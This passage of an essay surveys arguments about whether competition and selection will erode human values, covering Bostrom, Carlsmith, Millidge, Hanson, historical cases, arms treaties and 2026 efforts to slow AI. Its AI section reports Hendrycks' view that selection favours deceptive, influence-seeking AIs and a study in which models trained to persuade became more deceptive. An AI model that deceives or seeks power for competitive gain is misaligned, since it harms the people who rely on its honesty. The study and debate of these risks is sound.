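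Eventually there might be no conscious beings left. We don't usually think that a company is conscious apart from the people in it, or that a small piece of brain is conscious by itself. An economy of modules could be like a company with no people in it, producing enormous wealth that nobody enjoys. Bostrom would consider the absence of consciousness a catastrophe, but not the replacement of flesh and blood by machines in itself. He accepts that abilities might work best in human-sized bundles, for example if a mathematics module had to fit one particular language module. But he sees no strong reason to expect this once designers can copy modules at will and link them in ways that aren't possible with neurons.

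In the second future the workers are conscious but do nothing except work. People enjoy jokes, dancing and friendship because these helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but they might not do so in a later economy. The fittest worker might spend its whole existence improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Bostrom (2014) warns in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* against projecting our own feelings onto such a worker, and a mind that employers copied because it loved its job might enjoy every minute. Even so, a world full of these minds would have lost most of the things that people now live for.

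### Why the present is a poor guide

People today don't live like this. Bostrom attributes this to humanity being out of evolutionary equilibrium, meaning that our desires no longer match what would leave the most descendants. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. If technology and society stayed the same for long enough, people who wanted large families for their own sake would become more common. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control, whose women had nine children on average.

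Slow reproduction also keeps people comfortable, because average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. Suppose their number doubled every ten days and the economy doubled every year. After 100 days there would be 1,024 times as many uploads sharing an economy only 21% larger, so average income would have fallen by almost 99.9%. Settling space would not help for long, because even if uploads spread at the speed of light, the volume they could reach would grow only with the cube of time, more slowly than a population that keeps doubling. Unless somebody limited copying, uploads would end up with barely enough to live on and nothing to spare for hobbies.

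Play and art might survive as advertising, however. A peacock's tail is hard to fake because only a healthy bird can bear the burden, and human wit or poetry may work in a similar way. Bostrom is sceptical, because much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need. Uploads might also have easier ways to prove their quality. Banks already prefer account statements to a Rolex as evidence of wealth, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make showing off unnecessary. Some displays are also not worth preserving. Kwakiutl chiefs in the Pacific Northwest advertised their riches by competing to destroy vast amounts of wealth in public.

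Bostrom also describes two ways that people who care about more than growth could lose. They could run out of resources and die out, or they could survive indefinitely while their share of the world shrank. Suppose they start with half of all wealth and theirs grows by 1% a year, while their single-minded rivals' wealth grows by 2%. After 500 years they would be about 145 times richer, but they would own less than 1% of the total. Bostrom doubts that such a small minority could protect its property forever. Even if it could, he would call the result a disaster, because the rivals would have used up resources that could have supported better lives. That judgement assumes we want as much of what is valuable as possible, and somebody who only wanted good lives to continue somewhere might accept a tiny share.

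### When good values are a handicap

In a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says discussions of this question, including Alexander's essay on multipolar traps, tend to mix two problems. Some races, such as arms races and a wasteful rush to settle space, are traps that every participant would want to end. An enforceable agreement would fix them, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make agreements easier to enforce. In other cases, good values are themselves a disadvantage, and an agreement can't fix that because the side that benefits has no reason to sign.

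Carlsmith expects that people eventually won't be able to compete as workers, because advanced AI will do nearly every job better. But human values could still shape the world even if no human had a job, because the worker, the values that direct the work and the thing valued can all be separate. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, for example, the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value.

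*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) presents the case for optimism. Its name comes from an argument in the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, suppose the second player had a method that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then use the same method, since an extra mark on the board never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a method. Christiano's assumption is that agents with good values can likewise copy any competitive strategy that other agents use, in which case their values would not put them at a disadvantage.

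The usual illustration is a contest between a civilization that wants happy lives and one that wants only paperclips. Both can build the same ships, mine the same asteroids and fight the same wars. They differ only in how they use the resources they win, which is why Shulman thought a happy civilization could keep up in a race for space.

The assumption fails when a competitor has locust-like values. Carlsmith imagines a civilization that burns an entire galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next one. A paperclip maximizer would hate to do this, since a burnt galaxy yields no paperclips, and it would welcome a treaty against it. A civilization with locust-like values has no other use for the galaxy. The happy civilization must then either arrive second or burn galaxies too, which leaves nothing in the ones it wins.

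| Rival | Would it agree to stop the waste? | Could a good civilization copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wants paperclips | Yes, because waste costs it paperclips | Yes, and it would still have resources to use afterwards |
| Breaks any promise to win | It might, but nobody could rely on it | Only by giving up its own principles |
| Has locust-like values | No, because it wants growth and consumption for their own sake | Only by destroying what it hoped to use |

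Carlsmith lists other possible handicaps for good agents. They may have to protect frail human bodies, or spend effort making sure their successors share their values. They may also want to think carefully before launching anything they can't call back, which would give a reckless rival a head start. People often point out that liberal democracies have competed well so far. Carlsmith replies that we can infer little about all the political systems that might be possible from about a century of evidence.

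He also admits the locust example is a bit of a cheat, because he chose the values that would win. Nobody has to create a civilization like that. He does think selection pushes in that direction, since an agent that starts to value growth for its own sake may gain a small edge. The size of that edge depends on physics. If Sandberg's calculations are right, burning a whole galaxy would make settlers hardly any faster, though it could still provide energy for more probes or weapons.

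### What competition might preserve

In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman put genetic material from a virus into a test tube with everything it needed to be copied, and repeatedly moved a sample to a fresh tube. Molecules that copied faster took over. After 74 transfers, the molecules had lost more than four fifths of their length, including the parts the virus needed to infect anything. Sotala (2012) uses these molecules in *Technology will destroy human nature* as an analogy for AIs that win because they don't have to respect human life and property.

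Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, points out that plankton compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no perfect plankton has replaced all the others. When one kind becomes common, other species evolve to counter it, and rarer kinds benefit. Spiegelman's molecules, by contrast, had no enemies and needed only to copy quickly. This suggests that competition makes competitors simpler when the task is simple and fixed, and can make them more complex when their main obstacle is each other.

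Millidge recognizes that diversity alone isn't worth much, and also argues that selection favours whatever holds a group together, because people who cooperate usually beat people who fight among themselves. Affection helps people keep allies, anger leads them to punish cheats, and play and curiosity help them discover better ways of doing things. Other mammals have versions of these drives. Millidge sees rules such as "thou shalt not steal" as shortcuts, which societies teach because people can't work out whether each theft would benefit them.

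This requires agents to be roughly equal in power, communicate well, gain from trade, and remember how others behaved. They also can't be clever enough to calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them. Millidge isn't sure that future AIs would meet these conditions. Settlers at the front of Hanson's wave might not meet them either, if they seldom dealt with the same neighbours twice.

Several people objected in the comments on the *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*. One argued that agents who cooperate only because it benefits them will turn on their allies as soon as it stops doing so, and that such cooperation isn't friendship. Another noted that corporations also have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only corporations "would be a dead one". A third pointed to how humans have treated weaker species. Millidge largely agreed,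 and claimed only that competition can produce good things and that it did so in human evolution. Bostrom could accept this much weaker claim.

Millidge's argument also doesn't establish that consciousness would survive. Carlsmith thinks it might, if any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, because even locust-like settlers would need to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems. *Why Are We Conscious?* (Bidner and Francois, 2025) presents a model in which consciousness adds nothing to production, but natural selection can still favour it because it helps individuals secure desirable partners. The model is a counterexample to the simple argument that competition must remove whatever is unproductive. It would be less reassuring if future minds didn't need partners, or could choose them through Bostrom's auditors.

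Too much competition can even produce weaker competitors. In Slate Star Codex's *Studies On Slack* (2020), Alexander imagines a planet where an eye has two parts, and the first is a useless burden until the second evolves. Harsh competition would eliminate every animal with only the first part. With some slack, a few might survive long enough to develop the second, and their sighted descendants would outcompete the other animals. With no competition at all, eyes would never spread. Millidge thinks slack mostly produces random drift away from anything useful or valuable. Both can be right, since one lucky accident could make up for a lot of useless drift. This gives competitors a reason to keep some spare capacity, but they might spend it on experiments instead of art.

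### Why so much has survived

Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won* answers Alexander's essay by comparing its examples with the real world. Kingdoms don't reliably expand until they break. Most military budgets stay at a reasonable share of the economy. Foragers never quite died out, and most communities get most people to do their part.

The next essay in the series, *Perfect Competition*, explains this by arguing that real competition must be far from perfect. Economists call a market perfectly competitive if it has many buyers and sellers, identical goods, full information, free entry and exit, and no transport costs. Prices then fall to the cost of production, and sellers have nothing left over. Mowshowitz accepts that a world that worked entirely this way would lose all value to the people living in it, but the actual world still has plenty.

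Very harsh competition also tends to undermine itself. People with nothing to spare stop raising children, maintaining infrastructure and defending shared norms. Then an unexpected threat arrives, the social order collapses, and people start again. Mowshowitz thinks the expectation of ruthless competition often does more damage than the competition itself. Bostrom similarly suggests that communities that expect to lose may cut back on what they enjoy before any rival forces them to.

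This is a good answer to anyone who thinks competition is about to ruin everything, but a much weaker one to Bostrom, who also thinks the present is full of good things and explains why that might be temporary. Mowshowitz concedes most of this. In a static future with very advanced technology, shocks might stop and competition might become much closer to perfect. Hanson's colonists, whose technology has stopped improving, live in roughly that future.

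### Accepting the change, or welcoming it

In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) asked whether our descendants would want what we want or whether evolution would change their values. He has come to accept that it will. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz describes a debate in which Hanson said that people took on new values when they became farmers and partly returned to the old ones as they grew rich. Another speaker was happy to start liking different foods but did not want to stop caring about eating food they like. The speaker also worried about AIs that only wanted profit, and Hanson replied that people already want profit.

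Hanson also thinks resisting would sacrifice too much. In *On Evolved Values*, he writes that a civilization that clung to its inherited values would be "slowly rotting", because it would lose influence compared with what it could have had. He allows that a stable arrangement might let maximizing reproduction serve other values too, but thinks it could be hard to maintain for long. Alexander is much more worried. In a review that Slate Star Codex Abridged reposted, he argues that if minds can edit themselves under brutal competition, they will cut out love, family, art and hobbies.

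In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson counts AIs as descendants because people are giving them their own habits of love, laughter, law and inquiry, and he thinks that fighting one's descendants because they are strange is an evolutionary mistake. He means "descendants" literally. Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* defines a descendant as anything that inherits one's features and tends to pass them on. Readers objected that this gives nobody a reason to care about AIs, because people are attached to particular human beings and to shared human experience, not to descent in general. They seem to be right, since people who use contraception ignore what natural selection favours and aren't making a mistake. Hanson's point about change is harder to dismiss, because few people today would want their ancestors of a thousand years ago to have fixed everyone's values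 permanently.

The British philosopher Nick Land welcomes the process that Bostrom fears. In *Against Orthogonality* (2013), Land argued that what Bostrom calls instrumental goals are the only real purposes, and that intelligence aims above all at more intelligence. Carlsmith reads him as believing that capitalism already tends towards power for its own sake. The founders of effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, wrote that they had no particular allegiance to biological life. Many others who call themselves accelerationists simply predict that faster progress will make people better off, which could be true even if selection had no moral authority.

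Bostrom argues that winning doesn't make the winners worthier. If a plague killed every mammal on Earth, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would think their victory was good. Land might answer that human values also came from selection, so we have no independent standard for condemning the next winners. But where a value came from doesn't settle whether to keep it. Parents may love their children because evolution favoured parents who did, and they can go on loving them even if that love no longer helps anyone compete.

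### AI as the competitor

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks applied the selection argument to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions: AI systems differ, developers base new ones on old ones, and companies and armies keep the ones that help them compete. Hendrycks expects this to favour systems that replace people, deceive when it helps them and gain influence, even if few developers want such systems.

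*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people may lose their influence little by little, even if AIs never seize power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions that keep putting people first may fall behind those that don't.

Some small-scale evidence suggests that competition can change how AI systems behave. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained language models to win over simulated audiences. In the sales task, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing. Such problems appeared even when the researchers told the models to be truthful. But the simulated audiences could not sue or warn their friends, so the models faced few of the penalties that usually deter deception.

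In a 2025 talk, Millidge offers a reply based on such penalties. If most AIs have values that overlap with people's, they have good reason to band together against the few that don't. AIs might be better at this than humans, because they could communicate faster, remember every betrayal and perhaps read one another's thoughts. Even if this worked, the coalition would need a reason to include people who could no longer contribute much. Millidge suggests connecting human brains directly to AI systems so that people can contribute, but admits to having no good answer yet.

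## Can a society, or the whole world, stop competing?

Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more energy would help their economies. Assadi uses this example to show that practices that look like a competitive disadvantage can be widespread and last for decades. But he suspects that societies have this freedom partly because people today have unusual wealth to spare and technology is changing unusually fast. The rapid change leaves selection little time to favour the institutions best suited to one level of technology before the next arrives. If growth and invention eventually slow down, societies may lose both protections.

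At least one of Assadi's three conditions would have to hold to keep competition from deciding the future. A world government could forbid an advantageous practice everywhere, independent states could coordinate strongly enough to do the same, or defence could become so strong that a society could ignore its rivals.

### A lower bound

Assadi shows how to turn these conditions into a rough probability. Take some invented figures. Suppose there is a 70% chance that no world government will arise. If none does, there is a 60% chance that states will also fail to coordinate. If both fail, there is a 50% chance that defence won't be strong enough either. The chance that all three conditions are missing is then

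0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21

Anyone who accepts these figures should give an evolutionary future at least a 21% chance. The second and third figures must be probabilities given that the earlier conditions have failed, because the conditions affect one another. For example, strong defences make it harder to conquer the world, so defence is more likely to have the advantage in a world without a single government.

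The result is a minimum because each condition only makes it possible to choose the future. A world government might ignore the problem, fall apart, or choose badly because it can't foresee the consequences of its decisions over a very long time. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that competition is certain to decide the future if all three conditions are missing. It also leaves out the chance that humanity dies out, or loses control to AI systems, before any of this matters. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption is changed at a time.

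| Change | Chance of an evolutionary future |
|---|---|
| None | At least 21% |
| With all three conditions missing, competition decides the future nine times in ten | At least 18.9% |
| There is a 20% chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first | At least 16.8% |
| When at least one condition holds, humanity still fails to choose one time in five | 36.8% |

Lowering the minimum to 1% would require 99% confidence that at least one condition will hold, and about 78% confidence at each step would be enough to reach that. The condition also has to last. Assadi points out that a world government that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have covered only a tiny part of the time that Earth can still support life. Meeting a civilization from another planet would also raise the problem again, but he sets that possibility aside.

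### Living behind a barrier

Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers could not reach them. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where a few people still live by hunting and gathering. The sea no longer protects them. The people of North Sentinel Island shoot arrows at visitors, but India could easily land a force there. They now depend on India's decision to forbid anyone to go near the island.

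Tokugawa Japan is a more famous case of a society that seemed to opt out. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war, and Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that by the end of the century Japan probably had more guns than any other country, and that it then gave them up. The Tokugawa shoguns, who took power in the early 1600s, gathered the gunsmiths in a few places, required a licence for every order and bought so few guns that many smiths had to find other work. Perrin thought that Japan's warriors disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a swordsman from a distance, and that they could safely act on this dislike because the islands were hard to invade. He was writing during the nuclear arms race and wanted to show that people can choose to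 give up a weapon.

Historians have since corrected much of this story. The shoguns and regional lords still had guns in their arsenals, and gunnery schools still taught. The historian David Howell described in 2009 how common guns were in the countryside, where farmers used them to drive off wild boar and deer. Japan kept the gun but stopped improving it. Peace is a simpler explanation for this than the pride of swordsmen, since Japan had no major war for more than two centuries after the government put down a revolt at Shimabara in 1638.

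The peace depended on the sea, which kept foreign armies away, and on the shoguns, who kept the lords from arming against one another. The shoguns limited most lords to a single castle and made them leave their families in the capital, in effect as hostages. Japan therefore had something close to Assadi's first condition within its own borders.

Japan could not control how long the sea would protect it. News of China's defeat in the Opium War alarmed Japanese officials a decade before Perry came. In 1841 the gunnery expert Takashima Shūhan demonstrated Western methods near the capital, and the next year the government relaxed its order to drive off foreign ships on sight. But reform was slow, and when Perry arrived in 1853 the government could not turn him away. Japan's experience shows that a country can go two hundred years without improving its weapons and not suffer for it, as long as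 no dangerous enemy can reach it. It is poor evidence that a country could do this with armed rivals next door, because Japan's rulers never tried it under those conditions.

Unlike Japan, the Moriori had no time to catch up. They settled the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, around 1500. According to their traditions, an ancestor named Nunuku-whenua forbade killing after bloody feuds. Men could settle a quarrel by fighting with staffs, but they had to stop when one drew blood. The Moriori kept this rule for centuries. It probably suited them, since a long feud could have ruined a population of about 2,000 on small, cold islands, and no outsider was near enough to take advantage.

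In late 1835, about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived with muskets on a European ship they had seized. The Moriori held a council. Some of the younger men wanted to fight, but the elders said that Nunuku's law still applied, and the council decided to offer the newcomers peace and a share of the islands. The newcomers killed around 300 Moriori and enslaved the rest. By 1862, after decades of slavery and disease, only about 100 of roughly 1,700 were left, though the Moriori have many descendants today.

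The invaders had been victims of the same process, because rivals with muskets had driven them off much of their own land in New Zealand. In Schmookler's terms, they fled one aggressor and then became another. The Moriori rule could last as long as everyone within reach shared it, but it gave no protection against people who didn't.

It's hard to say whether the Moriori's rule against killing caused their defeat. They outnumbered the invaders by almost two to one, but they had no guns and no experience of war, and many peoples who fought against muskets also lost. An exception for invaders would have done the Moriori no harm before the invasion of 1835, but it might not have helped them much either, since the ban on killing one another would still have left them without practice.

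In both cases, other people built ships that could cross the barrier. Space may eventually provide a much better barrier, one that no technology could cross. Assadi notes that within tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another completely. A society that reached that point could live however it liked, without fear of outsiders. Until then, like the happy civilization in Shulman's example, it would have to keep up with its competitors and put off most of what it wanted.

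### Agreements among rivals

Competitors sometimes restrain themselves without a higher authority making them. Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, worked out a way to share their waters in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences and divided the area into numbered spots, far enough apart that the boats did not interfere with one another. Each boat drew a starting spot by lot and moved along one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. This was fairly easy, because a fisher whose turn it was at a good spot would notice at once if somebody else was in it.

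States have more trouble. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in 1995 why rational governments ever fight wars when they could agree on the likely result and avoid the losses. Fearon's first answer is that they have different information. To prove that its nuclear forces would survive an attack, the United States might have to reveal something that would help an enemy attack them. His second answer is that governments can't bind themselves to keep an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, so they give it 60% of the disputed land. The land makes that country stronger, and nothing stops it from demanding the rest next year.

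New technology might help with both problems. Governments could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty. Cryptography might let a state prove one fact about its weapons without revealing others. But the same tools can also help states cheat. In a 2015 competition for deceptively innocent code, contestants had to write software for nuclear disarmament inspectors that would seem to work in tests but later accept fake warheads as real, so that a country could get credit for destroying weapons it had kept. The winning program changed how much of the data the software checked, so that a tiny amount of nuclear material was enough to fool it.

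The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful agreement of this kind. Chemists had warned since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. Every country eventually joined the agreement, and they have ended about 99% of the production and use of the chemicals it controls.

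Cutting CFCs was easier than most arms control for several reasons. CFCs gave a country little power over its neighbours. Chemical companies could make substitutes, and some expected to profit from them. Richer countries paid much of the cost for poorer ones, and treaty members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. The American government also calculated that cutting CFCs would prevent so many skin cancers that it would be worth it for the United States even if no other country did the same, so the United States, at least, did not face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

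Cheating also leaves traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

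The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, has none of these advantages except wide membership. It forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of its three official sponsors and secretly broke it from the start, building the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to be doing civilian research, did much of the work. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and many Western scientists believed them. The truth came out only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

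This is a clear failure of verification, but the convention did not collapse. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969, partly because it already had nuclear weapons and did not want to encourage poorer countries to develop a cheap alternative. It did not restart the programme when it learned what the Soviet Union had done. The Soviet Union gained no obvious benefit from its secret programme. It couldn't frighten anyone with a weapon they didn't know about, and it broke up without having used its stocks.

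So most governments have kept a promise they could probably break without anyone finding out. The most likely reason is that few see much use for a weapon that is slow, unpredictable and liable to infect their own soldiers. The Soviet government did see a use for such weapons, and the convention could not stop it. An agreement to give up something that would decide wars and could be built in secret would be far harder to maintain than either of these treaties.

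### Trying to slow AI in 2026

AI may be a technology of that kind, and people at the companies leading its development have said they feel trapped. In July 2026 senior employees of several of these companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work and asked for government support for a worldwide slowdown of automated AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly agreed the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

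Less than a week later, four people who paid for the companies' chatbots sued all four companies. They argued that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly cheat their customers and break antitrust law. The plaintiffs did not object to a company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The AI companies were in much the same position as the Illinois car dealers, who could ask for a law but could not make a deal with one another. Amodei had foreseen the problem and written that the government would need to mediate such talks, or at least allow them.

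The government's own contribution was a voluntary accord, which President Trump and the leaders of six large technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September. Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, lists its main commitments as internal monitoring, outside reviews and oversight by company boards, none of them legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although the two governments had just set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

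Anthropic then slowed down slightly on its own. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.) Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No security incident prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is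 Paused For Six Weeks*).

The delay to the training run will probably have little effect on the technology as a whole. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep finding improvements while the training run is on hold.

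Amodei also proposed that companies should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait in the meantime. The AI Futures Project expects waiting periods to do more, provided that companies keep to them throughout the period of rapid progress that it forecasts:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
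|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Restraint by one company is unattractive because a six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead and give the world less than a week of extra time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post put the reasoning into figures. A careful company might think there is an 80% chance that things will go well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then be a mistake, even though the company thinks the race is very dangerous.

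Another commenter asked how anyone could know that the delay was real, since Anthropic might have finished training one set of models and not yet been ready for the next. A third replied that an employee would probably expose the company if it were using the announcement as cover. Whistleblowers are a weak substitute for inspectors. In the Soviet case, it took well over a decade for one to come forward. Amodei's proposals would work better because they include independent evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee.

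Amodei hopes that companies will copy each other's caution as well as their capabilities. When somebody takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this. Here, unusually, a company gains an advantage by holding back. But this works only when a practice's appeal to staff or customers outweighs its disadvantages, which is unlikely to be true of a long pause.

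Amodei calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland disagrees, arguing that making them that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would go back to developing AI as slowly as possible without losing, so the pace would still depend on China.

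OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI becomes compared with people. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before it passed each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want the leading companies to agree on the limits.

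Any such agreement needs a way to measure capability. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes one suggestion, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It may be a poor measure, because predicting text is probably only part of what makes a model capable, and companies might find ways to game it to stay under a limit. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That may be unfair, since a limit that moves can still slow a race. But nobody has yet said who would decide when to move it, and the companies that want to go further would have the strongest reason to call for moving it.

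AI resembles biological weapons more than CFCs, because outsiders can't easily judge how far a laboratory has got and no harmless substitute exists. Unlike biological weapons, AI is also extremely useful to whoever has it. An agreement on AI would have an advantage over most treaties in that only a few companies and two governments would have to agree at first.

### One power over everyone

Bostrom argued in his 2004 paper on human evolution that only a singleton could control selection in the long run. In the earlier example, people who care about more than growth get 1% richer each year and their single-minded rivals get 2% richer. A tax of about 1% a year on the rivals' wealth would keep the two groups' shares constant. But if one country imposed the tax and spent the money on art and leisure, its economy would grow more slowly than its neighbours' and the problem would reappear between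 countries. Because a singleton has no neighbours, it could let people and firms compete as much as they liked and use taxes or laws to make sure that the winners were the kind it wanted.

Assadi considers two ways that a world government might arise. The first is that states might gradually hand over power to international bodies. At present these bodies can offer or withhold benefits but can't compel anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds trying to build weapons. The second is that one state might conquer the rest, which would probably require an enormous lead. By Assadi's figures, the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of the world's output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar jump could take a country with 15% today to 95%. Its output would have to grow about 108-fold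 relative to everyone else's. This would take 47 years if it grew ten percentage points a year faster than the rest, and nearly 470 if it grew one point faster.

Even 95% might not be enough. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more influence than its economy alone would. A cheap and reliable defence against nuclear missiles could suddenly change this if only one country had it.

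The obvious danger of a world government is that it might be a tyranny with no countries outside it. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, points out that past dictatorships had to worry about neighbours who were visibly richer and freer, and about falling behind them. A world dictatorship would have no neighbours, so it could let its economy and science stagnate. Stagnation might even make the regime more secure, because a ruler who forbids all change doesn't have to work out which changes are dangerous. Advanced AI could make such a regime last much longer. AI officials would not have to age or die, and their rulers could check whether their values had drifted and restore an earlier copy if they had.

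Hanson worries that a world government could decline without anyone intending it. He observes that animals, firms, legal systems and large pieces of software all tend to become rigid and fragile as they age, which he calls rot. This normally does limited harm because younger competitors replace them, but nothing could replace a world government when it began to fail. There would also be no outsiders to expose its weakness, as Perry's ships eventually exposed Tokugawa Japan's.

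Under Bostrom's broad definition, a singleton could be a world order that enforces only a few rules, such as a ban on creating agents with locust-like values. It would need much less power than one that managed everybody's lives, but it would still have to know what everyone was doing and be able to stop anyone who broke the rules. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require limits of this kind, but he finds them frightening. He compares the enforcers to Cronus in Greek myth, who ate his children so that none of them could overthrow him. He also doubts that anyone could eliminate competition completely. Officials, factions and ideas would still compete inside the world government, and selection among them could slowly change its purpose.

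Assadi raises another difficulty for all three conditions. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to stop competition is less likely to work. A plan that did work could also make something else worse. With the invented figures used earlier, a political movement that raised the chance of a world government from 30% to 40% would lower the minimum chance of an evolutionary future from 21% to 18%. If more than three in ten of those additional world governments became permanent tyrannies, the movement would add more risk than it removed, assuming the two outcomes are equally bad.

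A movement that raised the chance of strong coordination from 40% to 50% would do slightly better, lowering the minimum to 17.5% without putting anyone in charge of the world. Assadi suggests that this may be the more promising approach. However, strong coordination is not sharply distinct from world government. He isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many in the 1780s, under its very weak first constitution. States that set up inspectors and penalties strong enough to stop every member from racing might, in effect, have created a world government.
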